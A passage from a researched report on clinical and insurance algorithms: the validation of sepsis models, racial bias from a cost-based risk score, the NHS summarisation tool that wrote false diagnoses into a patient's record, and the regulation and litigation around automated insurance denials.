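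Researchers disagree about how to handle false alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They think this happened because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the silence then blocks the later, correct alert. A hospital considering this approach should probably test it on its own stored scores first.

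None of the three studies measured whether patients survived more often. Many hospitals have not moved to the better version. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic told Wong's team that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### The score that predicted cost

Health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, such as someone with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease who is repeatedly admitted to hospital. They cannot offer it to everyone, so many use a commercial score to decide who needs it most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such score, which affected millions of people, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

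The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a convenient substitute for illness because sick people generally need more care and every insurer already records what it pays. But cost also depends on whether patients can get care. Black patients in the United States have less access, and health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients.

Suppose two women have the same three chronic illnesses. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other cannot easily take time off work or reach a clinic, and her care costs $7,000. If the programme enrols patients with predicted costs above $10,000, it takes only the first woman. The second may need the help more, because her illnesses are less well controlled. Making the model more accurate would not help her, since even a perfect prediction of cost would exclude her. The model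 can produce this result without using either woman's race.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing Black and white patients who had the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, although the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

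Those figures come from a simulation in which the researchers gave places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier white ones, so they measure the size of the disparity, not what a new model would achieve. The researchers also trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. When they predicted the number of active chronic illnesses instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled. That is a large improvement from changing only the predicted outcome, although it is smaller than the improvement in the simulation.

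In response to the criticism, the developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on an experimental version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which removed most of the measured bias. The experiment's success does not establish how soon health systems using the old score received a better one.

### Passing a test against the wrong outcome

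An independent validator who tested the care-management score against patients' later costs, or Epic's first model against billing codes, would have had little reason to fail either one. Even with correct arithmetic, neither test would have measured what mattered to patients. The model that Earnest allegedly built to replicate its underwriters' decisions has the same weakness, because a perfect match with those decisions would not show whether they were good.

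Developers choose such outcomes because bills and diagnosis codes already exist for every patient, while finding out who had sepsis may require a doctor to read the notes. Dutta and colleagues had data on nearly 200,000 encounters and checked their definitions by reading 35 records. If a doctor had to review every case, developers would have far less data to train on.

Validators can still look for the problem without reading every record. They can take people with the same score and compare them on a second measure that the developer did not use, as Obermeyer's team did with uncontrolled illness. For a warning system, they can exclude every score produced after a clinician has acted and test how well the remaining scores predict the outcome. Before looking at any results from either check, someone needs to ask what the hospital will use the score to decide.

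Better definitions only partly solve the problem. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only if somebody orders a culture and gives antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes patients whose sepsis went untreated, so a correct alert about one of them would count as false. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that complete the definition, which makes the alert look correct. Wong's team found no change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that this effect was small. Silent testing avoids the effect because nobody sees the alerts.

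### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found from survey data, in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias on their own data. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using models without local accuracy testing, and more than a third were using models without local bias testing.

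The data came from a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, according to MedTech Dive. Some of the models were for billing and scheduling, where an error is usually less dangerous than a missed case of sepsis. Hospitals reported their own testing, and one that said it had tested a model could have run a study like Michigan's or looked quickly at a few dozen cases.

Hospitals that built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to larger systems were more likely to test their models than hospitals that relied on their records supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Patients need that testing more when a model is bought, because bought models are often developed without any local data, unlike those a hospital builds from its own patients' data. Nong told the University of Minnesota that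 hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit local patients.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the federal office for health information technology (ASTP), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains* gives ASTP's testing rates as 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. It also reports that 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

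The reported share of hospitals testing their models for accuracy rose from 61% to 82% in a year, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Nong and colleagues counted only tests on a hospital's own data, while the federal figure may include other kinds of evaluation. A hospital can also count as testing its models when it has tested only some of them. For example, it might have evaluated its scheduling model but not its sepsis score. ASTP reports that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. Three-quarters of hospitals said that several groups shared responsibility for evaluation, which may bring in more expertise or may lead each group to assume another has done the work.

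A large hospital can test a model locally without much difficulty. It can run the model for a few months without showing staff the scores, and an analyst can then compare the scores with what happened to patients. Small hospitals take longer to collect enough cases, even if they can afford the analyst. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the Sepsis-3 definition. At that rate, each would need nearly a year to reach 100 cases, the lower end of the usual rule of thumb for a validation study. Under the definition based on the federal quality measure, they had 19 cases, and each would need almost five years. Epic might well have released another version by then, so hospitals of this size would do better to pool their cases and test the model together.

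## A false AI-written diagnosis in an NHS patient record

General practices in England are smaller than most hospitals, but each practice or local network chooses its own AI tools and must make sure they are safe. One such tool, Anima Health's Annie, drafted the false diagnoses of type 2 diabetes and heart disease in the London patient's record. Annie drafts summaries of hospital letters about patients and suggests codes for their records, and a member of the practice's staff is supposed to check both.

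### How the error came to light

Around the time the patient went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, an entry appeared in his record listing chest pain, shortness of breath and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". Nolan found no mention of tonsillitis in the entry. It dated his diabetes to late the previous year and listed several drugs with their doses, all of them wrong. The hospital letter supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road in "Health City", with an invented postcode. Only the timing suggests that Annie was summarising the letter about his tonsillitis.

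A medical summariser, whose job is to enter incoming letters into patients' records, saved the wrong version. Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke for the NHS, said the summariser was distracted while correcting Annie's draft.

When the man received the invitation to diabetic eye screening, he worried briefly, then assumed it was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse asked about his diabetes. He said he didn't have it, and they looked through his notes together. He later requested his full record and found the entry labelled as generated by Annie.

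### How a language model can invent an illness

A language model writes a summary one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from the continuations it calculates are likely given its instructions, the letter and what it has written so far. If the letter is clear, it supports most of the likely words. But the model uses the same calculation whether a word comes from the letter or is merely common in similar letters. Once it has written "type 2 diabetes", a diabetes drug with a normal dose becomes a likely continuation. An invented history can therefore be medically coherent, and a reviewer who checks only whether the summary makes sense may miss the error.

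The address may help explain what went wrong with Annie. If the letter was a poor scan, the software may have extracted almost no text from it, leaving the model to write a typical hospital letter. The model may also have copied the address from its instructions. Developers often put a made-up sample letter there to show the format they want, and "456 Care Road" looks like something from a sample. Both explanations are guesses that Anima could test by looking at the text its software sent to the model, but the company did not answer Fortune's questions.

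A simple program could have caught this error by searching the hospital's letter for each diagnosis in the draft. A letter about tonsillitis in a healthy man would probably not contain "angina" or "diabetes", so the program would have flagged both. It would miss subtler mistakes, such as a dropped negative. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. An AI scribe, a tool that turns consultations into notes and letters, left out "null", and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. The program would not have flagged this error, because the word "demyelination" was in the source.

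### How a false entry spreads

People read the text of a summary, but other software relies mainly on codes. Practices record diagnoses in SNOMED, a standard set of medical codes, so that a computer can find every patient with a given condition. Each month, a system called GP2DRS extracts a list of patients with diabetes from practices' records for eye screening. Patients need a diabetes code to be included. Local screening services must use GP2DRS as their main source, according to *Diabetic eye screening cohort management*. NHS Digital's *General Practice to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening (GP2DRS)* describes the extract as "entirely reliant" on correct information in practices' systems. A screening invitation can go out without anyone opening the original hospital letter.

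Nolan does not report that anyone filed a diabetes code for the London patient. But if the patient's invitation came by the usual route, his record must have contained one. Annie suggests codes along with its summaries, so the summariser could have added both the summary and the code to the record by saving the wrong draft.

Automating the screening list makes sense because diabetes can damage eyesight before a patient notices anything, and an unnecessary invitation does much less harm than a missed one. Screening services also require a clinical review before taking anyone off the list. Both are sensible precautions against missing a patient, but they make a false diagnosis easier to add than to remove.

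A false diabetes code can affect other decisions too. QRISK2, the heart-risk formula built into practices' record systems, counts diabetes as a risk factor, so the code would raise the patient's score. A doctor who refers him to a specialist might use software that drafts the letter from his record, and the draft would list diabetes. If the specialist repeats it in a reply, the practice will receive a real hospital letter that appears to confirm the diagnosis. Both letters would still contain the error after the practice corrected the original entry.

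The London patient at least received a letter that made no sense to him. If Annie had instead left a real diabetes diagnosis out of a summary and nobody had added the code, the patient would have received no invitation and might not have known to expect one.

### Was it human error?

Noble called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said that Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before the practice files it. His account has some merit, because the summariser noticed that the draft was wrong and so did not show automation bias. People save the wrong version of a file in every kind of software, and summarisers who work without AI also misread letters and choose wrong codes.

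Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee has a point about the process. If a distracted summariser loses a summary typed from scratch, the record has a gap and the letter still needs summarising. When the summariser using Annie lost the correction, the false draft went into the record instead.

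The number of drafts also matters. Suppose a practice handles 20,000 letters a year and one draft in 200 contains a false diagnosis. Even if staff catch and correct 98 of the 100 false diagnoses, two enter patients' records every year. In NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), a survey of suppliers in South East England, Anima reported that 93 practices there used its document tools. With the same invented figures, those practices would file 186 false diagnoses a year, and each might regard its own two as unusual.

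Annie's actual error rate could be far lower, but one patient's case cannot show that the error was a one-off. The patient found it because he was healthy, received a puzzling letter and met a nurse who asked about it. Anima or the practices could search their records for "456 Care Road" and learn within minutes whether the same invented letter had reached anyone else. To look for other invented content, they could take a sample of summaries that staff had saved unedited and compare it with the original letters.

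Similar errors have since turned up with other tools. Stanciuc reports that in 2026 Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected cases of mistakes by AI scribes. One summary recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. These cases do not show how often any of the 27 scribes that England's health service uses makes mistakes, but they are evidence that invented content is not limited to one practice.

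The summariser's slip was the immediate cause in London, but Noble's explanation does not cover why a draft known to be wrong could still be saved unchanged. The software could keep every draft outside the record until the reviewer confirms each new diagnosis separately. A practice could also ask a second person to confirm any new long-term illness. Few letters report one, so this would take much less time than checking every letter twice.

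It is also unclear whether a clinician reviewed the draft. Nolan writes that a clinician must review the output of tools in Annie's regulatory category before it enters the record. Noble referred only to a "human reviewer", and summarisers are often trained administrative staff. Someone without clinical training can compare a summary with a letter, but may be less likely to notice that angina is very unusual in a man in his twenties.

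### What the NHS safety standards required

Two NHS clinical safety standards apply to a tool like Annie whether or not it counts as a medical device. DCB0129 requires the supplier to keep a log of the ways its product could harm patients and to write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. DCB0160 requires the organisation using the product to make a similar assessment.

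Anima's log for Annie should have listed the risk that a summary would include an illness missing from the letter. If the only safeguard listed was human review, the practice should have considered in its own assessment how that review could fail, for example if the phone rang while somebody was correcting a draft. If it had considered this seriously, it might have found the problem with saving drafts before it affected a patient.

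Anima told the South East survey that its document product met DCB0129. The survey relied on suppliers' own statements, and some other suppliers said only that they complied with everything. Nolan does not report whether the London practice had completed its assessment under DCB0160. A practice needs a clinical safety officer for this assessment, and dozens of other practices may be separately assessing the same product.

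On 9 June 2025, about six weeks before Nolan's article, NHS England warned that staff were widely using ambient voice technology, the software behind AI scribes, that did not meet its standards. According to Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), any such tool that summarises medical information had to be registered with the MHRA as at least a Class I medical device. Practices also had to complete the DCB0160 assessment before using one, and they or the individual user would be liable for a non-compliant tool.

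Annie works on documents, so the warning did not strictly cover it. It would have passed the registration test anyway, because Anima had already registered it in Class I. This is the lowest-risk class, which includes bandages, and suppliers can generally place products in it without outside certification. A Class IIa device needs a certificate from an independent approved body. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that summarising gives software a medical purpose because it manipulates the original text. He thought some companies with Class I products should have had Class IIa certification. Anima was applying for it.

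Class IIa certification would have required an outside approved body to assess Annie before Anima supplied it to the practice. That body could have asked how Annie handled unreadable scans, or what happened to a rejected draft, but it could not have prevented a human summariser from being distracted.

NHS England's position was not entirely clear on letter-processing tools such as Annie, which files and codes letters and also handles summarisation. The South East survey report, dated October 2025, classed filing and coding tools as administrative software rather than medical devices, because processing a document does not itself diagnose or treat anyone. Elsewhere, the same report classed summarisation tools as Class I medical devices.

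### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 NHS England opened a registry of suppliers of ambient voice technology. Suppliers had to hold Class I registration and a current assessment under the NHS's baseline criteria for digital tools, which cover safety, data protection and security. They certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that they have completed the requirements. *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* states that NHS England does not endorse any of them. The registry doesn't cover document tools, but Anima had reported holding both credentials in 2025, so a similar registry for them would probably have listed Annie.

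The bigger change came on 29 July, when the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) took voice tools out of device regulation if they are intended only to summarise a conversation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Until then, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* had treated software that uses generative AI to summarise as a likely medical device. A tool that suggests diagnoses, or that saves notes and orders tests without review, is still a device. If the MHRA applied the same reasoning to documents, Annie's normal work would also fall outside device regulation.

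Under this approach, a product's status depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets out in its instructions and advertising. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes that work identically, only one of which is a device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis". Invented content does not by itself give a product a new purpose, so a false diagnosis of angina would count as a fault in an administrative tool. The MHRA still expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of invented content through design before relying on warnings.

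The Royal College of Physicians objected that regulators could treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed that doctors would have to judge the accuracy of products they had no training to assess. Patients lose less protection than the change might suggest, because Class I registration had not required an independent test of accuracy. But device makers must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and this monitoring could show whether an error like Annie's was a one-off.

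According to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, suppliers still generally need to register their products as medical devices to join NHS England's registry, even though the MHRA no longer regards many of those products as devices.

On the day of the MHRA's announcement, the two bodies sent a joint letter to NHS leaders. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), they asked boards to make sure that users review AI output before relying on it, that staff know how to report incidents, and that contracts let the organisation deal with a supplier's updates to its model. They addressed the letter to hospital trusts, regional teams and the boards that plan local care, but not to general practices, where the Annie error happened.

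NHS England's guidance also advises organisations to audit the notes these tools produce, using data collected independently of the manufacturer. A single practice would probably learn little from this. If one draft in 200 contains a false diagnosis, a practice that compares 50 drafts a month with the original letters has only a 22% chance of finding one each month. If the 93 practices in the South East each checked 50 and pooled the results, they could expect to find about 23 among 4,650 drafts a month.

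## Algorithms and human sign-off in health insurance denials

US health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for, and a doctor usually has to sign a refusal on medical grounds. Critics accuse some insurers of arranging their human checks so that staff could approve the software's result without studying the patient's case.

### Where software enters a coverage decision

Prior authorisation is an insurer's agreement, given before a patient receives a treatment, to pay for it. A doctor sends a request with notes and test results, and the insurer checks whether the treatment meets its criteria. Software can compare requests with the criteria, approve those that clearly meet them and pass the rest to a person.

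Post-acute care follows a hospital stay. For example, a woman who has broken her hip may spend weeks in a nursing home learning to walk again while her insurer reviews her progress and decides whether to keep paying. An algorithm can predict on the first day how long she will need to stay. Insurers also review bills after treatment, and software can flag those that look unjustified.

Many of the disputes concern Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities. About half of its 67 million members have traditional Medicare, which the government runs, according to The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*. The rest have Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run. These plans use prior authorisation widely, while traditional Medicare required it for only a few services until 2026.

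### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the insurer Cigna had built a system called PxDx that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. PxDx compares the procedure on a bill with the diagnosis. If Cigna's list does not accept that procedure for that diagnosis, the claim goes into a batch for a doctor to reject.

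Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months. According to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a former Cigna doctor described the process as "click and submit" and said that 50 claims took ten seconds. The typical review may therefore have been shorter than the average. If doctors spent 50 seconds on one claim in fifty and a fifth of a second on each of the others, the average would still be 1.2 seconds.

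Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple tool that checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures and speeds up payment to doctors. The company added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Much of this is fair, since a list of accepted pairs is hardly AI, and a denial issued after a blood test comes too late to prevent the test. But the patient can still be billed for it and may hesitate to have another.

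Cigna did not explain in its reply what the doctor's signature was for. A clerk can send a bill back for correction if the mismatch is only a coding error. But when the insurer is deciding that a patient did not need a procedure, the reason for the procedure may be in her notes, which a list of codes cannot take into account. Many states therefore require an insurer's doctor to review such claims. A 1.2-second review would plainly fail the OCC's test of meaningful oversight in banks, which is whether a reviewer has the capacity to evaluate an output.

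Two Cigna members sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it broke state rules by failing to conduct a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling did not establish that any denial was wrong.

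### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict, the software at issue in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, comes from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care by comparing her with earlier patients who had similar conditions.

An accurate estimate of how long a patient will need care can still be a bad limit on her cover. Suppose half of all patients like the woman with the broken hip need more than 20 days in a nursing home. On her first day, nobody could make a better prediction than 20 days. But if her insurer stops paying for such patients on day 20 regardless of their progress, about half will lose cover too early. A reviewer has to find out whether she needs longer, and by day 18 her therapist's notes will be far better evidence of that than the original prediction.

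The plaintiffs, Medicare Advantage members and the estates of deceased members, allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and overrode the clinicians treating the patients. They also allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an average over many patients, an employee who allowed one patient an extra week would have had to offset it with shorter stays for others.

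UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. But a company can call a prediction a guide in its written policy and still judge its staff by how closely they follow it. In that case, internal targets and emails would be better evidence of the tool's role than the policy.

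The plaintiffs are now entitled to look for that evidence. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of their state-law claims, but he let the contract claims proceed. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), he later confirmed that the plaintiffs may argue only that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own plan documents, in which it told members that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court will therefore have to consider who actually made those decisions, much as the CJEU did with SCHUFA and the banks.

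UnitedHealth opposed the plaintiffs' demands for internal records, but on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a broad set of them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* adds that these include records of whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' judgment. Chipman and Graham (2026) write in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court allowed the discovery because of the promise in the plan documents.

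The case is still some way from trial. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs had objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year before. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The parties had not yet argued whether the plaintiffs can represent other members as a class.

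### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges reverse. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Such a small group may not be representative, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of the error rate across all denials.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, 20 patients appeal, and 18 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%. If the appeals were decided correctly, 18 denials were wrong and 2 were right. Nobody has rechecked the other 9,980, so the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

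The range narrows when more refusals are appealed. At Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, patients or their doctors appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation and won about 80% of the time, according to figures from a congressional committee that ProPublica reported. That is about 16 reversals per 100 refusals, so Cigna could not sustain at least 16% of its refusals. This finding is much more useful than the 90% figure. Appeals are very rare in other parts of the market. PBS cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

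People who appeal also differ from those who don't. A doctor with a busy practice will probably contest the refusals that look most clearly wrong, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a missing test result, so the first reviewer may have been right on the evidence available. But a confused patient with no family nearby may never contest an obviously mistaken refusal.

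A better way to estimate the error rate is to draw denials at random, including those nobody appealed, and have independent doctors read the files. The inspector general of the US health department did this with Medicare Advantage refusals in a 2022 report and found that 13% of the refused requests for prior authorisation had met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier report from the same office found that plans reversed 75% of the refusals that people appealed. A 2026 report put the reversal rate at 95% for post-acute care, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026). Using 75% as the error rate would overstate it nearly sixfold, though an error rate of 13% is still bad for the patients concerned.

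The high reversal rates support a narrower criticism. If an insurer reverses nearly every denial that is appealed, its first reviews of those cases were poor, and it saves money on every similar denial that nobody appeals.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, brought this kind of review into traditional Medicare. Its pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), is due to run in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031. It covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A different technology company reviews requests in each state.

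A doctor can ask for approval in advance or provide the service and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company's software may approve a request by itself, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The usual appeal rights apply once Medicare denies a claim.

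The companies earn money from refusals and nothing from approvals. To calculate the payment for each refusal that stands, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts with Medicare's average spending on the service in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and timeliness. A company loses its payment if the doctor later wins on resubmission or appeal, and it bears the cost of handling every resubmission. By contrast, the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews.

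Whether wrong refusals are profitable depends largely on how often doctors contest them. A company that earns $200 for each refusal that stands would make $20,000 from 100 correct refusals. A poor quality score cuts payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. If the company also wrongly refuses 50 requests and doctors get 5 of those reversed, it is paid for 145 refusals and earns $26,100 even after the full 10% cut. If doctors get 40 of the 50 reversed, it earns $19,800 after the same cut, less than it would have made from the correct refusals alone. CMS can also audit a company and remove it from the programme, and this threat may matter more than the pay cut.

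*New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against WISeR, quotes CMS's actuary as warning of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible." According to the piece, the companies' share is up to 25% of the savings.

### Does the human review in WISeR change anything?

Friese, speaking for Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, told the hospital finance association HFMA that the company's software never denies a request and only flags those it cannot clear. This is an important protection if the clinician treats the flag as a reason to read the file. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* instead expect automation bias, in which busy clinicians defer to the software.

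Human review did not keep refusals rare in Washington. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes records that EFF obtained by suing CMS under the Freedom of Information Act. Virtix Health, the company assigned to Washington, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix and one other company together refused more than 20,000 requests. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". The rule on human review applied to all of these refusals, but a patient cannot tell from the rule how carefully anyone read her file.

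Doctors complained most about delay. CMS gave the companies 72 hours to respond, but EFF found one request that had been pending for 83 days. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approval times rose from one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones to 15 to 20 days for both under WISeR, according to a report from the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell (2026), a Democrat. Many of the delays affected patients with back pain, and doctors in Ohio wrote of patients crying at the bedside while they waited. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter in early February, some of them for 23 days.

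The launch was clearly rushed. About a month before it, Ohio's company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. New Jersey's company, Genzeon, took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Arizona's company, Zyter, blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for meeting the 72-hour limit. Hanson rightly notes that CMS's letters show it was supervising the companies, but not that any patient lost needed care.

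### The agency's case for WISeR, and the evidence so far

CMS argues that WISeR enforces existing coverage rules in areas prone to fraud and waste without changing them. Unnecessary operations also harm patients, and the programme excludes emergencies. The spending figures give CMS a good case, at least for skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that will not heal. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an analysis by the health research group KFF that found Medicare's average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent on all WISeR services in 2024.

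However, WISeR reviews skin substitutes only in states that have an active local coverage policy for them. Many of the complaints concern injections and nerve stimulators, which involve much less money than skin substitutes.

Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. From January to June 2026, visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the trend elsewhere, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). WISeR very probably caused most of the fall. Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Reviewers may have stopped useless injections, or patients in pain may have given up waiting.

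Nobody outside the companies appears to have published a test of their software either. EFF asked CMS for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented content. EFF's list of the records released by early December 2026 includes contracts, audit procedures and quality measures, but no such tests. EFF says that little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on.

In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, because the programme "substantially affects the rights and obligations" of doctors and patients (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that left the programme running expires on 11 December 2026. CMS's planning documents list cancer treatment, MRI scans and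 air ambulances among the services it might add to the programme.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

Since January 2024, a stricter rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and judge each patient by her history, her doctor's recommendation and her clinical notes. A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds. CMS told plans in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end post-acute care on that prediction alone. This guidance covers almost exactly the conduct alleged against UnitedHealth, though much of that conduct would have come before the rule.

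California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further in some respects. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Insurers may not use software that relies solely on data about groups of patients, which would rule out applying a 20-day average to everyone with a broken hip. They must also review the software's performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it.

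Other states have followed. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing number of laws that push insurers to show that AI supports human judgment without replacing it. Texas forbids using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part, and its insurance commissioner may inspect how a company uses one. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgment, not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, and review each medical refusal individually, which would be difficult when signing 50 at a time.

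Many patients fall outside these state laws. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, and it blocked several of the claims against UnitedHealth on that basis. It also largely keeps states from regulating the health plans of large employers that pay for their workers' care directly. The state laws do not govern WISeR either, so patients in Texas and Arizona depend on CMS's agreements with the companies.

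None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review or makes insurers record how long a reviewer had the file open. The existing time limits are all maximums. Since January 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans and some other insurers to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. WISeR also scores companies on meeting deadlines, and a refusal signed in 1.2 seconds would meet them.

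The reasons for refusals get somewhat more scrutiny. The same federal rules require a specific reason for each refusal and yearly public figures on prior authorisation. A specific reason helps a doctor contest the decision, but software can write one, and it does not prove that the person who signed the refusal read anything. In its audits of WISeR, CMS checks whether decisions match the coverage criteria. That is the right test of a decision, but it can miss how the reviewer reached it.

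Without much new technology, regulators could check how long reviewers spend on each request and whether their refusals are correct. ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds came from Cigna's own documents, so at least one insurer could already measure the time. An examiner could ask for the same records, identify the fastest reviewers, and have independent doctors reread a random sample of their refusals. The doctors would need to reread the files because a fast refusal can be correct, for example when a request lacks a required document.

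## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers test whether clinicians catch AI errors by giving them cases with known answers, attaching AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting the clinicians' errors. Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients. Records of how long a reviewer had a file open can be used to identify reviews too short to be real, but not to tell whether a reviewer who took enough time would have noticed a mistake.

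### Early studies with images

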